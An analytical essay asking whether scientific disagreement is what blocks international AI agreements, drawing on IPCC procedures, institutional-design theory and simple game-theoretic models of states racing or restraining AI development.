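# Is scientific disagreement what holds back international agreement on AI, and could an IPCC-style panel remove it?

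## What an IPCC-style panel does and what it is expected to do for AI

An assessment panel reviews existing research for governments and reports what researchers know, dispute and do not know, without making policy. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988 and has 195 member states. Since 2023, some researchers and officials have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needs a similar body. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now do at least part of that job.

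The case for an IPCC-style panel for AI usually starts from the slow progress of AI diplomacy. Governments have issued plenty of joint texts on AI, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers find them insufficient because many of the texts rely on voluntary commitments or loosely worded principles. These researchers want firmer rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of their proposals would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or computing power.

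An IPCC-style panel could help governments move toward an agreement on AI if they are holding back because they lack a shared understanding of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. If they have other reasons, even excellent work by the panel could change very little.

### How the IPCC works

Under its own principles (IPCC, 2013), the IPCC assesses the scientific, technical and socio-economic literature on human-induced climate change, its likely impacts, and the options for limiting it or adapting to it. It does no research of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and the ways of cutting emissions, respectively, and a Synthesis Report combines their findings.

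Governments control the start and end of this process, and scientists do most of the work in between. Experts first draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting, and the member governments then decide whether to go ahead and with what scope. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose from those lists and add other experts whose publications they know. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the officers should aim for a range of scientific views and a spread of regions, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries.

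An IPCC report goes through three rounds of review. The first draft goes to outside experts, and any interested expert may comment. The second goes to both experts and governments, together with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. The final draft goes only to governments, for written comments on the summary. During the sixth assessment cycle, reviewers sent in 206,478 comments, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024), and fewer than 14,000 of those came in the final round. The authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers. Where experts disagree and more than one view has real scientific support, the authors have to set out each view with its arguments.

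In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates meet in plenary and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording, with authors present to make sure that each change still matches the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". Longer texts get lighter review. Delegates "adopt" the body of a Synthesis Report section by section, and they "accept" the full chapters of a report without going through the lines. Delegates must make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, the rules provide for the differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded.

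In practice this seems to give governments more power to remove text than to add it. The chapter authors will object if a delegate proposes a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but a delegate who wants to delete a true but awkward sentence has a better chance. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays a case from the sixth cycle's Synthesis Report, in which Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the summary was published without the line. In return, the IPCC gets reports that governments treat as their own. Once governments have accepted a report, according to news.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, its findings count as a factual basis that all of them recognise, which makes it awkward for a negotiator to dispute the science later.

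The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Its reports may project future warming under different scenarios, describe the risks and discuss what various responses would imply, but they do not tell policymakers what to do (IPCC, 2024). For example, a report can state how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 1.5 degrees Celsius, but governments decide whether to aim for that limit, a question they took up in the Paris Agreement of 2015. An AI panel under the same rule could report how much a given kind of model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon and how well the known safeguards hold up, but it could not recommend a ban.

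Government control can also stall the panel's work. IPCC members have argued for nearly three years about when to publish the seventh assessment, as Reuters reports in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). A coalition of more than 30 countries, including European, Latin American and small-island states, wants the latest science ready for the UN climate talks of November 2028, when governments take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have pressed for more time. By the count in Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth failure in a row since 2024, and delegates have now postponed the decision to a plenary in March 2027. Several of the countries asking for delay produce a great deal of oil, gas or coal and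 may be obstructing, but Kenya's argument that a rushed schedule shuts out scientists from poorer countries is harder to dismiss. The dispute is over timing, and whether the evidence will be available when negotiations start, rather than over any scientific finding.

### The two AI bodies

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. It put Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, in charge of this "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI. His team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024 and published the first full edition in January 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) puts the writing group at 96 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30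 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The advisers could comment and register dissent, but the chair had full editorial control, as *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes. The report therefore didn't need any government's approval of its text, which is its biggest difference from the IPCC.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and belongs to the UN. Member states promised it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly set it up with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It has 40 members, and the UN describes it as the first global scientific body on AI. Its stated purpose is to provide the best available evidence for international deliberations. Bommasani, writing shortly after its creation, thought President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might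 already have put its role in jeopardy.

### Where the proposal came from

The proposal draws on the history of climate diplomacy. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs that human activity was warming the planet. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, and seven years later it reported that the evidence pointed to a "discernible human influence" on the climate. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, retells this history and raises the question of which recent event will look like AI's Villach in forty years. It also acknowledges that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years.

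People wanted a shared scientific understanding of AI before the current boom, and this was one motive behind the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier group of twenty-eight countries and the EU. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the need urgent, and by 2023 there were several proposals for an intergovernmental body to build expert consensus on advanced AI.

The most developed of the early versions is the "Commission on Frontier AI" that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their group, which included Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They argue that sharp disagreement among experts about advanced AI, for instance about whether it could cause human extinction, hinders collective action and may get worse as AI spreads. They add that some dangers call for action before they appear, which is hard to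 organise without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. They therefore think a representative group of experts who reached a common view could be "a promising first step" and might create a shared desire among states to reduce the risks.

Ho and colleagues are fairly doubtful about the commission they propose. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on about 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI and no robust discipline to protect the experts from political pressure. They conclude that a commission with broad political membership might fail to build consensus, and that quicker, less formal panels could suit the pace of AI better.

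Ho and colleagues also include a table showing which functions of an international institution could serve which goals. Building consensus is marked "Yes" for spreading the benefits of AI and for safe development and use, but "No" for managing geopolitical risk factors, where the "Yes" entries are monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute. This is a large exception, because they argue elsewhere in the paper that the geopolitical rewards of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it properly.

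A year later, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group to argue that shared scientific understanding "does not guarantee international cooperation" but had been a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. They wanted a slow report under the UN with governments closely involved, and a yearly one by independent scientists. They warned that AI would be harder than climate because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict and more closely tied to national strategic interests. Scholefield and colleagues, reviewing the treaty literature in 2025, list scientific consensus as one of five processes that an AI safety agreement would need, along with standard-setting, auditing, verification and incentives to take part.

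### The argument in three premises

Put as an argument, the case for a panel as the way to international agreement has three premises:

1. States fail to agree on AI because they disagree about the facts.
2. A panel can reduce that disagreement.
3. Once the disagreement shrinks, agreement follows or becomes much more likely.

The OECD.AI essay comes close to claiming that factual disagreement is what holds states back. It argues that uncertainty about AI has made it hard for policymakers to work out a response, and that fear of doing too little or too much limits their options. This is plausible, but it describes indecision within a government. A treaty can also fail because governments have settled on different goals.

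Proposed compute limits illustrate how hard it is to separate scientific disagreement from other kinds. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, all of which favour international rules, the lowest training threshold is 10²¹ floating-point operations, while another starts at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. The gap may partly reflect different estimates of what a model of a given size can do, which better evidence could narrow. It may also reflect different appetites for risk or different guesses about what governments would sign, which evidence on model capabilities would not change.

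To reduce disagreement, a panel would have to get experts to agree with each other and, separately, get governments to accept what the experts say. Bommasani distinguishes evidence synthesis, which means gathering and organising what researchers have found, from consensus formation, in which scientists argue their way to a common position. He rates the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis available and thinks AI policy has no proper mechanism for forming consensus. An honest summary of a divided field is still useful to governments, though it also lets each one pick the experts it likes. The IPCC uses line-by-line approval to get governments to accept a text, but this does nothing to make scientists agree.

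The case for a panel depends on shared facts leading to agreement, but proponents argue least for this step. Ho and colleagues move from what states believe to what they want when they write that consensus could produce a shared desire to reduce risks. A government could accept all of an assessment and still refuse to sign an agreement because it expects a rival to cheat or hopes to win the AI race.

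How much this matters depends on whether a proponent is making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim, that factual disagreement is the main obstacle, needs all three premises. The weak claim is only that shared facts are a necessary first step. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues make the weak claim explicitly. Scholefield and colleagues make a similar claim by putting four other processes beside consensus. Ho and colleagues mostly make the weak claim too, given that they mention a first step and put "No" in their table, although their line about disagreement hindering collective action is closer to the strong claim. None of them states the strong claim outright. It is implied more by the way people promote panels, as when UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the new UN panel would provide "what's been missing". A listener could easily take that launch-day remark for a considered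 theory of why states disagree, though it probably isn't one.

The strong claim would be weakened if governments accepted a common assessment and still did not move towards an agreement. That outcome would not count against the weak claim, but an agreement that states reached without shared science would. Bommasani grants that governments have often set important policy without consulting scientists. A possible example of such an agreement within AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, which dates from 2024, before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. But the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It depended much less on the science than a cap on training compute would, because its parties needed no common forecast of what frontier systems will be able to do.

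Even if the weak claim is true, it gives little guidance on where to put the effort now, because verification may be just as necessary as shared facts. A better risk assessment will not help a government that already believes the current one but cannot check what its rivals are training.

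## Kinds of uncertainty and dispute in the theory of institutional design

Judging how much scientific disagreement matters requires separating it from governments' other reasons for refusing to sign. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, provides categories that help with this. It seeks to explain why international institutions differ so much. Some admit nearly every state and others only a few, and some have strong central authorities while others are little more than a place to meet. The article argues that states deliberately build institutions to solve particular problems, so the problem should largely predict the design. For AI, the same reasoning can also be applied in reverse, by starting with a proposed panel of scientists and asking which problem would lead self-interested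 states to build it.

Koremenos and colleagues start from the Folk theorem, a result in game theory which shows that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. They assume that cooperation between modern states is usually possible in principle, since these states deal with each other constantly. They name four obstacles to it: disputes over who gains, incentives to cheat, the number of states involved, and uncertainty.

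### Three kinds of uncertainty

They divide uncertainty into three kinds, which match the three elements of any strategic situation: consequences, preferences and choices.

Uncertainty about the state of the world means that states do not know the consequences of their own or others' actions. The missing knowledge may be scientific or technical, but also political or economic. For example, several states claim the Spratly Islands, off the southern coast of China, and any settlement would have to allow for uncertainty about how much oil is there and what it will be worth. Assessment panels work on this kind of uncertainty.

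Uncertainty about preferences means that states do not know what other states want. When India tested nuclear weapons, it might have been seeking an advantage over Pakistan or protecting itself against China. Pakistan could not have learned which from more research on nuclear physics. Asking India would not have helped much either, because a government with aggressive aims has good reason to present them as defensive.

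Uncertainty about behaviour means that states cannot see what other states are doing. If governments agree not to pursue technologies associated with biological or chemical weapons, some may be unable to tell whether the others are complying.

Standard game theory groups uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about preferences together as "incomplete information". Koremenos and colleagues separate them because they have different remedies. A demanding entry test can reveal something about what a new member wants, but not how much oil lies under a seabed. Koremenos and colleagues also note that uncertainty about the state of the world can sometimes make cooperation easier, whereas uncertainty about behaviour often makes it harder.

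Real disputes tend to mix all three. When European governments restricted imports of American beef from hormone-treated cattle, it was unclear whether they were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits. There was also scientific doubt, which on the authors' account ended when a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. An obvious compromise was to label the beef and let shoppers decide, but worries about monitoring the labels stood in the way. The expert ruling therefore removed the scientific doubt but not the doubts about motives and conduct.

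### Disputes that can survive full knowledge

A distribution problem arises when several agreements would benefit everyone but states prefer different ones. Canada and the United States, for example, know the total catch of Pacific coast salmon but have to settle how much of it each country gets.

The theory separates distribution problems from uncertainty, so not knowing who will win a negotiation does not count as uncertainty. In a distribution problem, such as the salmon quotas, states can see the possible outcomes and have to choose one. Under uncertainty, a state cannot tell which outcome an agreement will produce and knows at most the odds. An example is a joint project by Japan and the United States to develop an anti-missile system, where neither country knows whether the research will succeed, but both are sure that they will share the findings fully. Both problems can occur together,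 as in a fishing agreement that runs for years, where the size of future harvests and each side's share are both open.

States have no distribution problem if they all prefer the same arrangement. The problem grows as they care more about getting their own favourite, and it is worst when one side's gain is the other's loss.

An enforcement problem exists when a state would do better by breaking an agreement that others keep. Koremenos and colleagues measure it by how much a state must value the future for compliance to be worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 3 a year while everyone complies, 5 in the year it cheats, and 1 a year afterwards because the agreement collapses in response. Let *d* be the weight it puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. Compliance is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so the state complies if *d* is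 at least 0.5. If cheating brings 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75.

Technical standards are at the easy end of this scale, since nobody gains by departing from them. Arms control is at the hard end if a first strike could paralyse the other side, because both governments would still be tempted to break an agreement even if they knew all the relevant facts.

Scholars often treat suspicion as an enforcement problem too. In *Rational Design*, the closing article of the special issue, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue that many supposed enforcement problems are really problems of uncertainty. A state that cannot see what another is doing fears that the other might be cheating, and a state that does not know what another wants fears that the other would like to cheat. Better information can ease both fears. Where states do have an incentive to cheat, that incentive or the preferences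 behind it must change. In the issue's eight case studies, they found one example of changed incentives and none of changed preferences.

### Which problem leads states to a scientific body

The framework links these problems to five features of an institution: who belongs to it, which issues it covers, how far it centralizes tasks, who controls its decisions, and how flexible its rules are. It includes sixteen "conjectures" about these links, five of which bear most directly on a panel.

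**Pooling knowledge.** Conjecture C2 is that centralization increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. Centralization means that a single body carries out important tasks, and its least intrusive form is collecting information. States that lack the same knowledge can save money by looking for it together, as they do when they coordinate research in Antarctica. They may also gain from exchanging what they already know, even though each has private reasons to withhold or distort it. A common institution can structure the exchange so that states share information more honestly.

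Of the five conjectures, only this one provides a theoretical case for an IPCC-style panel, and it applies to such a panel only partly. A panel that reviews published research spreads the work of finding and weighing evidence, but it does little about evidence that governments and companies don't disclose. For frontier AI, this undisclosed evidence could include many of the most informative test results.

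**Watching conduct.** Conjecture C1 also predicts more centralization, in this case when states are uncertain about each other's behaviour. Cooperation through reciprocity depends on each state seeing what the others did. Without clear information, a state may punish a partner that complied or overlook one that cheated. The model for this conjecture is the law merchant, a system in which a central figure kept records of traders' behaviour, so that a dishonest trader would struggle to find new partners. A central body can also help distinguish deliberate cheating from an excusable lapse.

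Such a body gathers information, as a scientific panel does, but it needs different powers because it has to inspect particular sites or firms and report on named parties. An assessment of the literature can explain how someone might detect a secret training run, but it won't reveal whether a given state has started one.

Conjecture M2 is that states restrict membership more when they are less certain of one another's preferences. Demanding entry requirements test a state's intentions, because only states that value the institution's aims will want to meet them. The WTO makes applicants bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own, and NATO requires political and military changes before it admits a new member. Staying out can also indicate a state's intentions, as when it refuses to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

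A panel does badly by this standard. Joining the IPCC commits a government to very little, and a government that intends to race on AI could support a scientific panel as easily as one that wants restraint. A footnote to the article suggests a better test, which is whether a state accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state reveals something about its goals by agreeing to them, even before any inspector arrives.

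**Sharing the gains.** Two conjectures deal with distribution problems. M3 predicts that these problems lead to wider membership. Two states that measure themselves only against each other will treat every concession as a loss, but this effect weakens as more states join. More members also allow more trades, so a state that does poorly against one partner can do well against another. S2 predicts that distribution problems lead agreements to cover more issues, because states that gain from one rule can then compensate the losers on another issue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

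Scientists can estimate who would lose from a rule, which may help negotiators design the compensation, but governments have to offer it. These remedies also conflict with M2, because a small club of committed states can screen its members, while a large one has more room for bargains. The paper describes a similar conflict between enforcement and distribution, and suggests using membership rules for enforcement and a wider scope for distribution.

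### Is AI more like the environment or the Cold War?

Koremenos and colleagues expect the mix of uncertainties to vary by subject. Environmental issues involve enormous uncertainty about the state of the world, most of it scientific, and much less about what other states want. Late in the Cold War, each superpower had little uncertainty about the other's forces but serious doubts about what the other wanted. The contrast is slightly inexact, since knowing the size of an arsenal is closer to knowing a rival's behaviour than to knowing the consequences of a war. It is still useful, because anyone who takes the IPCC as a model for AI is implicitly treating AI like an environmental issue.

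AI seems to have the main difficulty of each. Experts disagree about advanced AI, which leaves plenty of scientific uncertainty. Governments also can't easily tell whether a rival that backs a powerful AI system is after growth, security or dominance. AI probably also lacks the main advantage of the late Cold War, since what a rival is training inside a data centre is harder to observe than missiles and bombers.

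The answer may also depend on the risk. Few governments want a chatbot to help a terrorist build a biological weapon, so motives should matter less there and the environmental comparison looks fairly good. It looks much worse for military AI, where the capability that alarms one government may be the reason another wants the system. A panel could therefore suit part of the AI agenda well but not the part where rivalry is strongest.

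### Limits and objections

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" does not formally derive its conjectures, although it points to close variants that others have proved. Each conjecture concerns a "main effect", meaning what happens to an institution's design when one problem gets worse and nothing else changes. Real problems interact, and the paper accepts that uncertainty about the state of the world can make a distribution problem harder to solve.

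Oatley (2001) gives an example in *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe*, from the same special issue. After the Second World War, European trade ran through about 200 bilateral agreements. Pooling debts and cancelling them against each other could have cleared an estimated $278.9 million of the $762.1 million outstanding in 1948, but the first attempt cleared only $1.7 million. Governments could not predict how pooling would affect their scarce reserves of gold and dollars, and they also disagreed about who should bear the cost of Europe's trade imbalances. Creditors such as Belgium wanted payment in hard currency, while debtors such as Britain wanted more credit. The European Payments Union solved the problem in 1950 with central clearing, flexible rules and, crucially, American money. Better forecasts alone would probably not have produced agreement, because the governments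 that stood to lose would only have known their losses more precisely.

Oatley's study is one of eight that tested parts of the framework. Koremenos and colleagues report that nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. The table gives the results for the five conjectures above and for two others that concern uncertainty about the state of the world.

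| Problem | Predicted response | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralization (C2) | Two for, one against with qualifications |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexible rules (F1) | Five for |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More power for each state to block decisions (V3) | Two for |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralization (C1) | Two for, one against with qualifications |
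| Uncertainty about preferences | More restrictive membership (M2) | Two for |
| Distribution problem | Wider membership (M3) | Two for, one weakly for |
| Distribution problem | Wider range of issues (S2) | One for, one against with qualifications |

The best-supported response to uncertainty about the state of the world is therefore a flexible agreement, which states can make without a panel. They can sign now, include escape clauses or a date for renegotiation, and revise the terms as they learn. So states need not wait for experts to resolve scientific disagreements about AI before they agree on a treaty.

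The evidence for C2 is also less relevant to scientific panels than it looks. The three tests concerned commercial arbitration, postwar payments and civil aviation. In the two that supported C2, "centralization" meant arbitration centres and a clearing union. None of the three tested whether states set up joint research when the science is unclear, or whether such research helps them agree.

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, makes this complaint more generally. He thinks centralization covers too many different things, and notes that nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two or fewer of the case studies. He is also unconvinced by the support for M2. One of the two confirmations came from a formal model that assumed the levels of uncertainty instead of measuring them, and the other concerned treaties on prisoners of war that any state could join. His criticism of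 measurement matters even more for AI. Every international dispute involves some uncertainty, so an analyst has to ask how much there is, but most of the case studies only noted that it was present.

Duffield's deeper objection is that distribution and enforcement problems have more basic causes. Whether they exist, and how severe they are, depends on the interests, power and beliefs of the states involved, and he thinks the framework should include these explicitly. The point about beliefs helps the case for a panel. If a scientific report persuaded a government that racing ahead would endanger its own population, the reward for cheating in the calculation above would fall below 5, and the enforcement problem would shrink. Factual disagreement is therefore less separate from the other obstacles than the definitions imply.

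Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal answer some of these criticisms. They say that power is compatible with their framework, and they see no clear reason why it should be correlated with the problems they study. Duffield disagrees, because power affects how much states worry about a rival's gains and how badly they suffer if a partner cheats. The framework takes preferences as given, partly to avoid inferring what states want from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but it allows beliefs to change as states learn how the world works. A later reply to Duffield, *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), defends the narrow focus on explicit, observable arrangements as deliberate, and argues that a common theory makes the case studies more useful together than separately. That is a reasonable defence of the scope, but a shared theory can't make up for the lack of a test on scientific bodies.

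Wendt's *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001) criticises the project from outside its rationalist assumptions. Wendt objects that it neglects rival explanations of how institutions get their form, and deeper explanations that might underlie the rationalist one. He also asks what kind of knowledge people need to design future institutions, as opposed to explaining past ones. Two of his points matter for AI.

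The framework treats uncertainty as risk, which means it assumes that states know the possible outcomes and their odds. For advanced AI, people may not even be able to list the outcomes. Koremenos and colleagues, who developed the framework, call this criticism "valid" but say they preferred to work on problems they had tools for. They add that flexible institutions would probably help with this deeper uncertainty too, and that negotiators have to replace uncertainty with a shared understanding before they can build much of an institution. They cite the early climate talks, which centred on reaching such an understanding, and claim that institutional progress was closely tied to success in reaching it. This directly supports the idea of a panel, but they assert it in passing and none of the case studies tests it.

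Wendt also points out that a rationally designed institution may still fail. The authors agree that effectiveness needs separate study, but set it aside to concentrate on design. They argue that if assuming institutions work helps explain their designs, the assumption gains some indirect support. That support is weak for a scientific panel. Governments may have created the UN panel on AI because they thought missing facts were holding them back, or because collecting information is about the least intrusive job they could give an international body.

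## What makes an obstacle binding: a worked example with two states

States may face several of these problems at once, and solving one will not always produce an agreement. An obstacle is binding if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would change the outcome. The term comes from economics, where Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco apply it in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) to whatever holds back a country's growth. Rodrik sums up the idea in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* as "not all constraints bind equally".

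Suppose firms in a poor country are not investing, loans there are expensive, and the electricity is unreliable. If cheaper loans alone would persuade the firms to invest, the cost of credit is binding on its own. If they would invest only with both cheap loans and steady power, the two obstacles bind jointly. A government that fixed only the loans would see no new investment and might wrongly conclude that credit had never mattered. The cost of credit could also be a real obstacle but a slack one, for example if firms complain about it but have enough cash to invest without borrowing.

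The strong claim for an AI panel is that scientific disagreement is the main obstacle to an agreement, which implies that the disagreement binds on its own. The weak claim is that shared facts are necessary, which would also be true if the disagreement bound jointly with another obstacle, such as distrust. Both claims fail if the disagreement is slack. Joint cases are probably common, since problems often make each other worse. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of a temptation to cheat, which is much harder to contain when states can't see what the others are doing.

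### A game of restraint and racing

A game with invented numbers can illustrate the test. Two states decide at the same time whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both show restraint, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 5 from its lead and the other gains nothing. If both race, neither gets far ahead and each gains 1. If either state races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which each loses 10, so the table subtracts the expected loss, 10*p*, from both states' payoffs in those cases.

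| Choices | Payoffs | With *p* = 0.1 | With *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 5 − 10*p*, other −10*p* | Racer 4, other −1 | Racer 0, other −5 |
| Both race | 1 − 10*p* each | 0 each | −4 each |

States act on the risk they believe in, so *p* here is a belief, and both states share it.

When *p* is 0.1, a state gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing if its rival restrains. If its rival races, the state gets −1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so both states race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both restrained. A game with this structure is called a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the enforcement problem.

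If the rival restrains, restraining is the better choice when 3 is greater than 5 − 10*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.2. If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the state does, so racing earns it 1 more than restraining, however high the risk. When *p* is above 0.2, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to restrain if, and only if, it is confident enough that the other will. Writers on AI also call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

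### Which game is the AI race?

The closest published model is in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, each loses *c*.

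A country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating against a cautious rival. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and in a coordination game if it is smaller. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second (*A* − *B* = 10) and that the cautious country still has a 30 percent chance of winning when its rival accelerates (*x* = 0.3). The gain is then 2, the same as in the example above, where racing alone brings 5 instead of 3.

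Several authors argue that the danger is already great enough to make the race an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make this argument about a race to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the race, partly because they think racing makes rivals more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, calculates how high the risk must be to change the game. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

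These authors mostly agree with Abraham and colleagues about the structure of the problem, but disagree about how large the risk is compared with the prize. A panel might help narrow this disagreement, because the size of the risk is partly a scientific question. The value of the prize is much less a scientific question, and states that agree on the probability of a disaster may still disagree about how bad it would be.

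In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the chance that the winner of a race loses control of its system at 15 percent and vary the harm from that disaster. In one of their scenarios, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. For two equally capable states in that scenario, their formulas give a pure race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and an assurance game if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

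In the simpler game, a second racer adds no risk, so neither state pauses if the other races. If a second racer added more than 10 percentage points to the probability of disaster, a state would do better to pause even if its rival raced, and trust would no longer matter. A panel might help answer whether two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one, which is a fairly technical question.

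### How much confidence restraint requires

In an assurance game, each state has to guess what its rival will do. Let *q* be a state's confidence that the rival will restrain. If the rival does, restraint earns the state 10*p* − 2 more than racing. If the rival races, restraint costs it 1. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

*q*(10*p* − 2) ≥ 1 − *q*, which simplifies to *q*(10*p* − 1) ≥ 1.

At *p* = 0.3, the state needs confidence of at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.5 it needs only 0.25, because mutual restraint now saves it from a much worse outcome. As *p* falls towards 0.2, the required confidence rises to 1, and below 0.2 no amount of confidence is enough.

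The forum post points out that the harm of losing the race does not affect where a Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a stag hunt. This is also true in the worked example, where the change depends only on whether 3 is greater than 5 − 10*p*. But the harm of losing does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint before it does the same. If a state lost 3 instead of 1 by restraining against a racer, the required confidence at *p* = 0.5 would double to 0.5, and if it lost 9, the figure would be 0.75. A government that dreads falling behind could therefore be in a stag hunt and still reasonably race, unless it was nearly sure its rival would show restraint.

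These figures depend entirely on the invented payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of the outcomes in their payoff tables. That order is enough to identify the type of game, but not to calculate how much confidence a government needs.

### Applying the test to a panel

Now suppose both states believe *p* is 0.1, and a panel convinces them it is 0.5. Both race before the report. Afterwards, each needs confidence of 0.25 to restrain.

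If each state's confidence that its rival will restrain itself is 0.4, both now restrain themselves. The report changed the outcome while everything else stayed the same, so the missing facts were binding. Each state also distrusted its rival, thinking it more likely to race than not, but this distrust was not binding. Even complete trust would not have stopped them from racing while they believed that *p* was 0.1.

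If their confidence is only 0.2, the report does not change what the states do. Racing has an expected value of −3.2 and restraint −3.4, so both race, and each faces an even chance of a disaster that neither wants. Distrust is now the binding obstacle. Before the report, the two obstacles were jointly binding, because more trust alone would not have helped at *p* = 0.1 either. By removing one of them, the panel made trust-building worthwhile for the first time, though an observer who saw both governments accept the report and carry on racing might call the panel useless.

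Facts and trust can also substitute for each other. Take two states that believe *p* is 0.3 and have confidence of 0.4 when they need 0.5. A report that raised *p* to 0.35 would be enough for restraint, and so would inspections that raised their confidence to 0.5. Each obstacle is binding, and negotiators can work on whichever is easier to reduce. But trust cannot make up for a *p* below 0.2, and a state with confidence below about 0.11 will race even if it is certain that racing ends in disaster, because it expects its rival to bring about the disaster anyway.

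Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar trade-off in a richer model. Two firms continuously adjust the speed of their AI development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by keeping in step with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also add a delay before each firm can see what the other has built. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay is. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk, it can last with any delay. The firms know the true risk, whereas a panel would change what states believe about the risk. The incentives should still work in much the same way.

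The test is slightly artificial because it holds *q* constant while *p* changes. As long as both states believe *p* is 0.1, each can work out that the other will race, so neither has good reason for confidence of 0.4. The 0.4 makes more sense as the confidence a state would have once both had accepted the report. A public report might raise that confidence by itself, because each government would know that its rival had seen the same findings. A secret assessment by a government's own scientists couldn't do this. Abraham and colleagues also want common knowledge of the risks, but think cooperation would still need robust ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

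A panel may also find that the risk is smaller than governments feared. Suppose two states believe that *p* is 0.3, have confidence of 0.6 and are both restraining. If a panel correctly tells them that *p* is 0.1, both will start to race, and each state's payoff will fall from 3 to 0. The accurate finding leaves them worse off because mutual restraint is worth more than mutual racing in this game even when there is no risk. If AI were safe enough and its benefits large enough, both states might prefer a race, and there would be no agreement for the panel to undermine. But anyone who expects a panel to bring about restraint is also assuming that it will find a high risk.

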